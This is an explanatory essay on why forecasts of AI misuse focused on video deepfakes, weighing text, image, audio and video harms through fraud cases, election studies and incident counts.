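# Why forecasts of AI misuse overrated video deepfakes, and what predicts which modality causes harm

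## What does it mean to say that a misuse forecast picked the wrong modality?

People have used AI-generated text, still images, audio and video to deceive, defraud and abuse others, but for years public warnings focused on realistic fake video, especially in elections. Before 2024, when more than half the world's population took part in major elections, commentators widely predicted a "deepfake deluge". Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda*, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants. They found that covert fakes meant to discredit candidates were infrequent compared with other uses of AI. Outside politics too, many recorded cases involved simpler material than video, such as doctored photographs or batches of well-written messages.

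Whether the forecasters were wrong depends on how one measures harm and how one attributes it to each kind of fake when a single attack uses several.

### The terms

A modality is the form of the AI output: text, still image, audio or video. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists criminal uses of each, including text that gives foreign fraudsters fluent English without the spelling mistakes that used to expose them, and live video chats in which a fraudster appears as a company executive. In 2023, a fake still image of a bombed Pentagon briefly pushed share prices down. Robocalls used synthetic audio to imitate President Biden in an apparent attempt to keep New Hampshire voters at home. Synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person is called a voice clone.

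Misuse means deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group in a way that may cause harm. This definition, like the one in *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), excludes accidents and malfunctions, such as a chatbot inventing a fact unprompted. In one case of misuse from that paper, a Philadelphia sheriff's consultants had AI fabricate flattering news stories for her campaign website.

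Writers disagree about what "deepfake" means. Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019) applied it only to video altered with machine learning. Daepp and colleagues point out that others have used it for sexual images of people who did not consent, for any believable AI depiction of a person or event, or for everything that generative AI makes. Daepp and colleagues reserve it for portrayals that are both hostile and covert. The choice of definition can determine the conclusion before anyone examines a case. Indian candidates authorised AI dubbing of their speeches into other languages, and influencers put the prime minister's likeness on a dancing rapper. India therefore had plenty of deepfakes in 2024 on the loosest definition but few on the strictest. A workable middle course is to call a deepfake any AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that realistically shows a person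 or event, and to name the modality each time.

A cheapfake is deceptive media made without AI. Paris and Donovan coined the term (as "cheap fake") for tricks such as slowing a recording down, hiring a lookalike, or labelling footage of one event as footage of another. Cheapfakes matter here because a propagandist without AI would use them instead.

Salience is how readily a threat comes to mind, regardless of how often it occurs or how much harm it does. A fake video of a president declaring war is far more salient than ten thousand polite emails about an unpaid invoice. Daepp and colleagues found that the word "deepfake" itself shaped what fact-checkers and officials in Taiwan and India expected, and therefore how they prepared. They ran training in spotting fakes and built or bought detection software. Those efforts did some good against covert fakes but were less suited to networks of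 accounts that used AI to reword the same political message many times, a tactic few people would think to call a deepfake.

### Five measures of harm

The simplest measure is the number of cases, and video was the least frequent of the four modalities in the collection of Marchal and colleagues. But a count includes only cases that somebody noticed and recorded. Theirs came from media reports, and they warn that the press prefers sensational incidents and that covert operations may never come to light. Counts may also miss more text than video, because a victim can see that a video was strange, but hardly anyone can tell that a chatbot wrote an email.

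Cases also differ enormously in size, so one can instead measure how much money victims lost, how many people a fake reached, or how badly it hurt each victim. The fifth measure, marginal uplift, is the harm an AI system adds beyond what the same people could have done with other available tools.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a country records 1,000 cases of AI misuse in a year. Of these, 800 are phishing messages that cost each victim $500, 100 are phone calls with a cloned voice that cost each victim $3,000, and 10 are fake video meetings that cost each targeted company $200,000. The other 90 involve still images. One shows a bridge collapse that never happened, and 89 are fabricated sexual pictures of private individuals. Suppose also that without AI the same criminals would have taken $350,000 by text message, $60,000 by telephone, and $1.9 million from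 the companies with forged emails.

| Modality | Cases | People reached | Money lost | Money lost only because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 800 | 400,000 | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Still image | 90 | 3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Audio | 100 | 2,000 | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Video | 10 | 50 | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |

Text accounts for the most cases and video for the most money lost. Still images rank first for reach because of the fake bridge collapse, and audio ranks first for uplift because the video gang would have robbed most of those companies anyway. No column measures severity. The 89 people in the sexual pictures may well have suffered more than anyone who lost $500, but there is no agreed way to compare those harms. If a forecaster had warned this country about video, its banks would think the warning sensible, while the police officers who open the case files would think it foolish.

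In real data, complaint counts and losses also give different rankings, at least for types of crime. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, AI-related extortion led to thirteen times as many complaints as AI-related business email compromise (fraud in which someone poses as a company's boss or supplier), but about a tenth of the losses.

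Of the five, marginal uplift comes closest to what a developer or regulator needs to know, because it isolates the part of the harm that a change to the AI system could prevent. It is also the hardest to observe. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models (2024)* uses a related idea, marginal risk, to assess models that anyone can download. Marginal risk is the risk these models add relative to older technology, closed models or some other baseline. To assess it, an assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk and defences that already existed, looks for evidence that the models add to that risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions made.

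The added risk looked low for software that searches other software for exploitable flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. It looked considerable for fabricated intimate images because, although people had made them with Photoshop for years, someone could now tune a model to produce pictures of one specific person and share that model with people who had no skill.

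The first of those judgements is now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI systems are now particularly good at finding software flaws. An estimate of uplift therefore needs a date as well as a baseline. It also needs credible evidence of causation, which is often missing. For example, the same report cautions that a rise in recorded cyberattacks could be due to help from AI or simply to better detection.

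In politics, AI has to improve on a high baseline. Daepp and colleagues observe that propagandists could often get photorealism from cheapfakes already. They found that AI's new advantages were letting operators vary the wording of posts to escape detection, work in languages they did not speak, and turn a written message into a video. The last advantage makes it harder to claim that video did not matter, because video can be useful to a propagandist without deceiving anybody about what a candidate said.

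### One attack, several modalities

Each case so far has involved one modality, but serious frauds usually combine several. A fraudster might make contact by text, use a cloned voice to create urgency, and keep a short video in reserve as proof of identity. These steps are part of an attack chain, which is the sequence of steps from choosing a target to the final harm. Each step can fail. The term comes from computer security, where it describes the stages of an intrusion.

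The theft from Arup, a London-based design firm, in early 2024 is the standard example of a video deepfake that worked. Construction Management, a trade publication, reported from the police account that it began with a written message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, inviting an employee in Hong Kong to a video conference about confidential transactions. Everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quoted a senior police officer as saying that the fraudsters had found video and audio on YouTube of the people they imitated and used deepfake technology to copy their voices. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office.

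It is hard to say which modality caused the loss. The usual answer is video, and the employee's early doubts support it, since the call is the most obvious explanation for how they were overcome. But the call would not have happened without the message, and nobody knows whether a conference call with good voice clones and no pictures would have worked just as well. Recording the full loss under text, audio and video counts the same money three times, and any particular way of splitting it is hard to justify. The most defensible method is to ask which step would have failed without AI, but that requires a guess about an attack that never took place.

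Video can also be the first step in a fraud. In July 2026 the FBI warned of AI videos on social media in which one of its senior leaders appeared to urge fraud victims to file complaints on a website. The site, a copy of the bureau's own, collected each visitor's name, telephone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss, then displayed a message that someone would be in touch. The video draws in people whom criminals have already defrauded, but any second theft would happen later, perhaps in an ordinary phone call. An analyst who sorts cases by the most striking fake would group this scheme with the Arup theft, although video plays a different role in each.

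Because an attack is a chain of steps, an impressive fake can add little harm. If a step already succeeds nine times in ten, a perfect fake at that step raises the yield of the whole attack by at most a ninth, assuming the other steps don't change. Even a crude improvement can double the yield when it helps with a step that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. Predicting which modality will do damage therefore requires some knowledge of where attacks usually fail, and the realism of the output is a poor guide to that.

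### What might make one modality more harmful than another

Four features might explain why attackers choose one modality over another. Production cost is the money, time, skill and source material needed to make a usable fake. Voice clones, unlike phishing emails, require a recording of the person. Distribution friction is whatever makes it expensive or difficult to get the fake to its target, such as a platform that removes it. Verification difficulty is how hard it is for the target to check a message before acting on it, which depends on the situation as well as the fake's quality. Emotional payload is the fear, urgency, affection, greed or shame that the message produces.

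All four concern the fake and its target. Daepp and colleagues doubt that limits on quality, cost and distribution explain why covert political deepfakes were scarce, and point to the people who would have made them. Indian content creators told the researchers they feared defamation charges, or losing clients if a deception came out, so several made their use of AI obvious. Such fears restrain a consultant with a reputation and a business to protect but do little to restrain someone posting anonymously or a gang abroad, so an explanation that works for domestic election campaigns may be useless for fraud.

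It is unclear whether forecasters chose the wrong modality. Video was central to the Arup theft, one of the largest known AI frauds on a single company, and it is common in fabricated sexual material. Phone calls in a relative's cloned voice, often described as the threat that the fixation on video obscured, account for a small part of the AI-related losses in the FBI figures. The record is also incomplete, because the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected end in March 2024 and synthetic media has become easier to make since then. A warning about video that looked wrong in the 2024 elections may have been right about fraud, or it may have been early.

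## What did forecasters predict, and why did video get so much attention?

Most people who warned about deepfakes gave neither a date nor a probability, so it is hard to tell whether a warning was wrong or just early. The clearest exception was a bet among AI researchers, which the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018). They bet cocktails on whether, by the end of 2018, a deepfake video of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it.

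A narrower version of the question, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, ran on the forecasting website Metaculus. There, 81 people gave a combined estimate of 20% that a deepfake video of such a candidate would reach two million views. None did, but the forecast was still respectable by the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 here, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.81 for 90%.

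In May 2019 someone made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem to slur her words by slowing down a recording of her, without using AI. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported that the video got 2.2 million views in 48 hours on one Facebook page alone.

### What people expected of video

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), the best-known early survey of AI misuse, covered video as one threat among several. Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors looked up to five years ahead and described automated phishing, personalised propaganda, and realistic footage of heads of state making inflammatory remarks they never made.

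Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, were more definite about elections. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, quotes their view that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". That prediction has no deadline, so no election can prove it wrong. Their article also discussed the "liar's dividend", which lets a guilty person dismiss a real recording as fake, and events soon gave this idea more support. In Malaysia in 2019, a minister and his supporters said that a sex tape was a deepfake. In Gabon, the president looked so odd in a New Year's address that opponents called the video a deepfake, and soldiers cited it when they attempted a coup a week later. Ajder and colleagues report that experts found no sign of manipulation in either recording.

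Warnings about deepfakes multiplied before the 2020 US election. Senator Marco Rubio said that an enemy of the United States once needed aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, but now needed only "the ability to produce a very realistic fake video". Representative Adam Schiff told social media companies to act before "viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". A retired general who had worked in US Cyber Command called deepfakes a potential existential threat. Charlet and Citron (2019) urged campaigns to prepare. In a survey that Meneses cites, 42% of people thought it very or extremely likely that somebody would use deepfakes to mislead voters in 2020.

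Hardly anything of the kind happened. Meneses found that the most discussed fake in the months before the vote was a video of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which President Trump tweeted. In a more serious deception, someone circulated a 64-page dossier on the Chinese business connections of Biden's son under the name of Martin Aspen, an invented analyst whose portrait was an AI-generated still image. In *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*, Raterink (2021) called the dossier case perhaps the only notable use of synthetic media in the campaign.

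CNET's *Deepfakes' biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn't what you'd think*, published before the vote, reported that experts agreed a fake video of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt the election. They worried more that people would stop trusting real recordings.

The same fear returned as the technology improved. In April 2024, *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the concerns of two political consultants, Julius van de Laar and Craig Oliver. The article noted that 44,000 votes in three swing states had decided the previous election. There is no good evidence that a deepfake decided the 2024 election, and the campaign's best-known AI fake, the Biden robocall, was audio. Evidence from 2023 had already given some reason for doubt. In *On the way to deep fake democracy?*, Łabuz and Nehring (2026) identified 85 relevant elections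 in the 2023 and 2024 calendars and, late in 2023, searched for reports of deepfakes connected to them. They found cases in 11 countries and assumed some minor effect on the result in two. They relied mainly on English-language media, so they may well have missed local cases.

Crime experts also put video near the top, but together with audio. In February 2019, 31 people from universities, companies, police forces and government met in London to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Small groups sorted the crimes on four scales: harm to victims, profit to the criminal, achievability, and "defeatability", on which a high score meant that the crime would be hard to stop. The organisers then calculated

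severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit).

Taking the lower of the two sums meant that a crime ranked high only if it was both feasible and damaging. Audio and video impersonation ranked first. Delegates imagined criminals posing as an elderly person's child on a video call, phoning to ask for access to a secure system, and faking footage of politicians. University College London's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), called all of these "deepfakes", a word that people mostly use for video.

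The ranking was a good forecast of fraud. Phishing tailored to each victim was also in the top group, and the Arup theft was the kind of impersonation the delegates feared, although they thought individuals would be easier to rob this way than institutions. But they overlooked sexual abuse. They tended to rate severe harm to one person below lesser harm to many, and their list had no separate category for fabricated sexual images, which were already the main use of deepfake video.

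### Forecasts that did better

About a year before the 2020 election, the security firm Nisos said it did not expect widespread use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns in the near term, including in that election. Meneses calls this a clear minority opinion, but it proved correct. Few other forecasts were specific enough to test.

Paris and Donovan argued in their work on cheapfakes that successful deception had never depended on advanced technology. This implied a prediction, though not a dated one, that better technology need not produce much more deception. The 2020 campaign fitted that view. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* gives the example of a viral video in which a crease in Biden's shirt looked like a hidden wire during a debate.

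In 2018, Tim Hwang, who then directed a programme on AI ethics at Harvard and MIT, asked IEEE Spectrum why nobody had yet seen a political deepfake when the incentive looked so obvious. Hwang (2020) offered an answer in *Deepfakes*, a paper for a NATO-affiliated research centre, based on what a propagandist would need to make one. A convincing custom fake required enough footage of the target, people who could train a model, a believable script, and processors that cost a few thousand dollars each. One research team had used eight processors. A false caption on an old photograph cost almost nothing and could spread just as well. In a second assessment that July, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang added the propagandist's need to avoid being traced.

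Hwang's other prediction has held up poorly. He expected detection software to limit the threat from fakes made with popular apps, because each app would leave plenty of samples for training the software. He thought the larger danger would come from well-funded groups that built their own models. But Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on detection, writes in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) that consumer tools can now produce polished audio and video in minutes, and that the results reliably fool non-experts on social media and in low-resolution video calls.

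Early warnings about text had a mixed record too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English paragraphs, for fear of misuse. Hwang cited that decision as an example of overstating the threat. By the 2020 election researchers were worrying about GPT-2's much stronger successor, GPT-3, yet Raterink found that the misleading material in that campaign came from verified political accounts and largely authentic grassroots activity. The harm forecast from machine-written text therefore did not appear in that election, and neither did the harm forecast from video. The text forecasts look better now because fraudsters have since begun using machine-written messages, which the FBI includes in its list of criminal uses.

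Fewer people made forecasts about audio. Axios' *Defending against audio deepfakes before it's too late*, apparently from 2019, called it "video's forgotten step-sibling" and predicted that in the United States it would mostly worsen scam calls, white-collar crime and political mischief. Lyu told the reporter that in a couple of years a computer would probably be able to say anything in a particular person's voice. A possible early case dates from March 2019, when the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 after a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The firm's insurer blamed synthetic speech, but Ajder and colleagues note that nobody released a recording to prove it.

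The Axios article was largely right about the kinds of harm but too hopeful about defence. The best detector in an international competition made mistakes only 0.22% of the time, and the reporter concluded that defenders might keep pace with forgers in audio, if not in video. Lyu now says a few seconds of recorded speech are enough for a convincing clone, and that the flaws listeners once noticed have largely disappeared. By 2024 journalists were taking the threat more seriously. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from a network of investigative reporters, called audio fakes a major threat to that year's elections.

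Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection technology, made the most useful early measurement. In the summer of 2019 they found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 the previous December, and 96% were pornographic. Every person in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman, and nearly all were actresses or musicians. Four websites dedicated to deepfake pornography had drawn more than 134 million views. The 96% covers only videos that the researchers could find by searching pornography sites and video platforms, so it excludes fakes shared privately, and it doesn't measure harm. Still, it was good public evidence of how people used deepfake video in 2019, and the US government's audit office repeated the finding within months. According to GAO's *Deepfakes* (2020), the technology could influence elections but its main use so far had been pornography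 made without the subject's consent.

Sceptics made their case again before the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, argued that generative AI lowered propagandists' costs but gave them no new abilities. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, added that lower costs would matter little, because falsehoods were already plentiful and a small, partisan group consumed most of them. They estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance towards misinformation. Their evidence came mostly from rich democracies, and they did not rule out worse effects elsewhere. They also warned that alarm about elections could draw attention away from sexual images and scams, which is close to what happened.

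| Forecast | Modality | Harm expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and co-authors, 2018 | All | Automated phishing, personalised propaganda and fake footage of leaders | Fraudsters adopted AI text; footage of leaders had little known effect on elections |
| Researchers' wager, 2018 | Video | A candidate deepfake with two million views by the end of the year | No such video of a national US candidate |
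| Chesney and Citron, 2018–19 | Video and audio | A tipped election; liars calling real recordings fake | First part has no deadline; second part soon came true |
| London crime workshop, 2019 | Audio and video first, text close behind | Fraud and political manipulation | Right about fraud; no category for sexual images |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Text | Misuse of machine-written text | Little sign of it in 2020; fraudsters use it now |
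| Axios, about 2019 | Audio | Scam calls, white-collar crime, political mischief | Largely right about the harms, too hopeful about defence |
| Paris and Donovan, 2019 | Cheapfakes | Deception that needs no AI | Right about 2020 |
| Ajder and colleagues, 2019 | Video | More sexual deepfakes | Right |
| US politicians and security figures, 2019–20 | Video | Chaos in the 2020 election | Did not happen |
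| Nisos, 2019 | Mainly video | No widespread use in 2020 | Right |
| Hwang, 2020 | Mainly video | A narrow threat, mostly from custom-built fakes | Right about cheap alternatives; wrong about popular apps |
| Simon and colleagues, 2023 | All | Little change in the spread of misinformation | Covert fakes were infrequent in India and Taiwan in 2024 |
| Political consultants in Hetzner, 2024 | Deepfakes in general | A decisive effect on the US election | No good evidence of one |

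Several forecasters in the table who were right about elections were wrong about detection or said little about fraud, so the group doesn't divide simply into alarmists who were wrong and sceptics who were right. The most consistent error was to expect one dramatic video to change an election result.

### Why video?

Some of the usual explanations for this error account for alarm about AI in general. Fewer explain why the alarm settled on video.

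The availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, may well explain why video got so much attention. Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In an experiment that John Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought that result more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Warnings about deepfakes often gave readers a scene to imagine, which text rarely offers. One newspaper article told readers to picture the Democratic nominee endorsing Trump on the eve of the vote, and a Forbes article described Trump announcing a nuclear attack on North Korea.

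This evidence is indirect. It shows that the warnings took a form known to inflate estimates, but not that the people who issued them overestimated the risk themselves. The Metaculus result suggests that some did not, since forecasters who had to give a number settled on 20%. A politician who thinks an event has a 20% chance may still describe it vividly without giving the number.

The people warning about political deepfakes also made the best-known examples. In 2018 the comedian Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed made a deepfake of Barack Obama to warn the public about the technique. A British think tank later commissioned videos of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn endorsing each other, and an American advocacy group made advertisements with a fake Vladimir Putin and a fake Kim Jong-un. By 2020 a well-informed voter could probably recall several political deepfakes, none of them made to deceive.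 These demonstrations also made the technique seem more widely usable than it was. Hwang points out that researchers chose celebrities and leaders partly because so much footage of them existed. Faking an obscure official, or an event with few recordings, would have been harder.

A second explanation is the belief that seeing is believing. People had treated recordings as strong evidence for more than a century, and convincing fakes seemed to threaten that trust. A New York Times essay of June 2019 was headlined "Deepfakes Are Coming. We Can No Longer Believe What We See." This belief explains the focus on pictures over text, but it is doubtful. Hwang's examples of crude edits that spread widely suggest that people share what fits their loyalties and that image quality matters little. Simon and colleagues observe that it has always been possible to manipulate photographs and film, and that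 the institutions behind accurate news adapted to both. It is also unclear whether pictures deceive better than sound. When the makers of a deepfake of Richard Nixon ran an online quiz, 49% of visitors thought his altered face was real and 65% thought his voice was. The visitors chose to take part and saw a single fake, so the result is only suggestive evidence against the assumption that pictures deceive better.

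Many forecasters also reasoned from what a model could do, not what an attacker needed. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) gives the example of a viral series seemingly starring Tom Cruise, which required months of training, expensive processors and an actor skilled at imitating him. A 2023 opinion essay in The New Atlantis compares two Russian deceptions related to the invasion of Ukraine. A crude deepfake of President Zelensky was exposed as fake within minutes, but investigators took a week to disprove a staged roadside bombing, apparently with real corpses in the car, and by then the invasion had begun.

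Cost alone cannot explain why political operatives stayed away from deepfake videos. In 2019 Ajder and colleagues found websites that sold custom ones for as little as $2.99, though one such service needed 250 photographs of the target and two days. People who wanted pornography bought these videos or made their own, and operatives could have afforded them too. Operatives probably stayed away because cheaper tricks worked as well and because they risked exposure, a danger that Indian creators later described to Daepp and colleagues. One cheaper trick was to put a false caption on real footage, but someone who wanted a sexual video of a particular actress had no real footage to relabel. Forecasters who asked only whether the technology worked could not see this difference between political and pornographic uses.

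Belief in other people's gullibility made all these fears worse. One form of this belief is what psychologists call the third-person effect, in which people think the media influences others more than it influences them. Simon and colleagues cite research by Altay and Acerbi in which people saw misinformation as a threat because they assumed that others would fall for it. That may explain why intelligent people who had recognized every deepfake they saw still expected the public to be helpless. It does not explain why they focused on video, since a gullible public would also believe fake text. Some warnings also did not depend on mass gullibility. The consultants in Hetzner's article could reply that a fake only needs to persuade a few thousand people in the right states. But bad weather or a strong advertisement might also decide an election that close, so the argument gives no special reason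 to fear video.

Money is the hardest cause to assess. Axios reported that technology companies, leading university laboratories and the US military were working hard to detect fake video, while audio got much less attention. Facebook put $10 million into a Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2019, and the Pentagon's DARPA ran a research programme on manipulated media. The New Atlantis essay argues that think tanks, academics and newspapers all gain from a frightening and ill-defined threat, because politicians want briefings about it and readers want a source they can trust. Commercial figures need particular care. Lyu repeats a cybersecurity firm's estimate that online deepfakes grew from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, with annual growth near 900%, but a sixteenfold rise over two years is a fourfold rise each year, or 300% annual growth.

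Funding may have increased because people were already worried about deepfakes. Hwang describes governments and companies acting because concern was already rising. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, complained in 2020 that few people were working on detection because there was no money in it. Deeptrace reported that deepfake video had little to do with politics, even though it sold detection tools, but its founder wrote in the same report that democracies around the world were at risk without countermeasures. Funding probably helped to keep attention on video after the early demonstrations had attracted it. Axios gives no funding figures for audio and video that would support a firmer conclusion.

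The best explanations for why forecasters focused on video are that its examples were vivid and that people trust recordings. Daepp and colleagues found that the word "deepfake" narrowed what defenders prepared for, which suggests how the focus on video could last.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Forecasters can reasonably reply that a warning isn't wrong if people heed it and so prevent the harm. Meneses makes this argument about 2020. He thinks the warnings were exaggerated, and that the exaggeration helped keep malicious deepfakes out of the election.

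Meneses gives four reasons for the absence of deepfakes. First, social media companies adopted rules. Facebook announced a ban on misleading synthetic video in January 2020, and Twitter followed in February with a policy on manipulated media likely to cause harm. Second, California prohibited deceptive recordings of candidates within 60 days of an election if the distributor acted with malice, and Texas also passed a law. Third, the public and the press had become more alert since 2016. Fourth, deepfakes were difficult to make and cruder methods were available. Meneses concedes that this last reason was at least partly independent of the warnings.

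A briefing from the law firm Steptoe, *AI Tech Evolution Poses Rising Business and Political Risks*, repeats what American intelligence officials told journalists, that China and Iran made deepfake audio and video for the 2020 election but never released it. This fits his argument well. They may have held the material back because they feared exposure, but they may also have been disappointed with the result or decided that the election was going well enough without it.

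Other facts count against prevention as the explanation. The 2018 midterms passed without a damaging deepfake before the platforms' rules or the state laws existed. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence of any effect. Detection was still weak in 2020, when the winning program in Facebook's challenge missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test set. Meneses thinks it very likely that platforms blocked several deepfakes before anyone saw them, but he gives no count. Twitter labelled 300,000 election tweets as misleading around the vote, and its summary of the labelling did not mention deepfakes.

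Bans by large platforms and public disapproval did not stop the production of sexual deepfakes, for which demand was strong. Reddit closed its main deepfake forum in February 2018, and the creator of a popular face-swapping app took it down, yet the number of videos that Ajder and colleagues found nearly doubled between December 2018 and the following summer. A defender of the prevention argument could fairly answer that pornographers had their own websites, while a propagandist needs Facebook or something like it to reach voters, so the comparison weakens the argument without refuting it.

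Propagandists deterred from making deepfakes may also have switched to other methods. Meneses accepts that fake news kept spreading in the months before the 2020 vote. Helmus (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, notes that memes, fake news pages and strident Facebook posts had, by many accounts, already undermined confidence in American elections. If a ban on deepfakes merely led people to make equally effective cheapfakes, it prevented no harm. The warnings prevented only whatever extra damage deepfake videos would have done compared with their substitutes.

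Any such benefit has to be weighed against experiments, cited by Łabuz and Nehring, in which repeated warnings made people more likely to judge real material fake. Gabon is an extreme example of that suspicion, although the president's poor health and long absence had already caused unrest.

The absence of successful deepfakes cannot show whether defences worked or the alarm was false, because either would explain it. If defences worked, platforms should have records of many blocked uploads, with a drop once forgers learned that their attempts were failing. If the alarm was false, platforms should have almost no such records. Companies could publish these counts by modality, along with the results of random checks for fakes that their filters missed, since a low count may also mean a poor detector. Internal messages from the groups in China and Iran would help even more, because they might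 show why the groups shelved the material.

Comparing places would also help show whether defences prevented harm. If they did, countries and states without them should have suffered more from political deepfakes, provided that the tools and motives were similar. Łabuz and Nehring's search found little sign of serious damage across many countries in 2023, but it relied on English-language reports, so it is weakest where defences are likely to be poor. Comparisons over time are harder to interpret, because deepfakes became much cheaper to make while rules and public awareness were also changing. A better test would compare neighbouring American states during the same campaign, one with a deepfake law and one without, and count both cheapfakes and deepfakes in each. If the law reduced deepfakes but total deception stayed the same, forgers had switched to other tools.

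## How often does each modality appear in recorded cases?

The most detailed breakdown of AI misuse by modality comes from Marchal and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or at Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online threats. It covers January 2023 to March 2024, and images and text appear in it far more often than audio and video. Video is the most common modality in some newer collections, but they count different things, so the difference may come from what they count rather than from a change in what attackers do.

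### The count for 2023 and early 2024

The researchers used a social listening tool to scan social media, blogs and news sites for possible abuses, and they searched by hand for articles that matched a list of keywords. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, 191 cases remained. Two of the researchers read each report separately, noted the tactics in it and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

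In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used an AI tool's ordinary abilities, for example to copy a voice or write fake news. The other cases were attacks on AI systems themselves, mostly by researchers looking for weaknesses. The modality table excludes those attacks and links ten tactics to four modalities.

| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 | 56 |
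| Sockpuppeting (running accounts for invented people) | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 48 |
| Scaling and amplification | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 44 |
| Falsifying events or documents | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| Sexual material showing adults without their consent | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Appropriating someone's likeness | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Infringing intellectual property | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
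| Targeting and personalisation | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Counterfeiting | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 86 | 78 | 51 | 43 | 258 |

Each number in the table is a count of links between a tactic and a modality, so one case can be counted several times. Readers therefore can't work out from the table how many of the 191 cases contained video.

Images account for 33% of the links and text for 30%, compared with 20% for audio and 17% for video. Audio has only eight more links than video, while text has 27 more than audio. Nearly all of audio's lead over video comes from impersonation, where audio has 28 links and video has 21. Across the other nine tactics, audio has 23 and video has 22. The difference between audio and video therefore amounts to a handful of press reports, which is weak evidence that forecasters should have worried about cloned voices instead of fake video.

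Many of the images were fairly mundane. People running fake accounts used them as profile pictures, and others used them to illustrate invented news stories. Party staff in the United States, Canada and New Zealand put AI pictures of urban decay and homelessness into campaign material.

Text's high rank depends on a broad definition of misuse. Scaling and amplification, a tactic that includes both bot networks and people who filled Amazon with machine-written books, provides 24 of its 78 links. Excluding scaling, counterfeiting and intellectual property infringement leaves text and audio with 44 links each, video with 42 and images with 69. This removes too much, because some of the mass-produced text was propaganda or fraud. Images lead with or without these tactics, but text is clearly ahead of video only if spam and copied books count as misuse.

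The choice of keywords may also have caused the search to miss some audio cases. The list included text models such as GPT and Claude, image models such as Midjourney and DALL-E, and one video model, Sora, but no voice-cloning service. It did include the general term "deepfake", which probably caught many audio cases.

### Later counts

Several later counts draw on the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms that accepts submissions from anyone. MIT hosts a tracker in which a language model sorts the archive's incidents by the main purpose of the AI system involved. The largest category is "Deepfake Video Generation". Booth (2026) reported in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that since 2023 incidents linked to deepfake video had outnumbered those linked to self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

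These results compare video mostly with accidents and malfunctions, so they support the warnings about video less than they appear to. Each incident can also have only one main purpose, so a fake video with a cloned voice probably counts only as video. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that the model's labels will sometimes differ from those of human experts.

Other counts from the same archive combine the modalities. The news site Cybernews found that 179 of 346 incidents from 2025 involved fake audio, video or images, according to TechRound. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, covered in 1,114 press reports. That study also lacked a denominator, since nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so it used the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site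 GitHub as a substitute.

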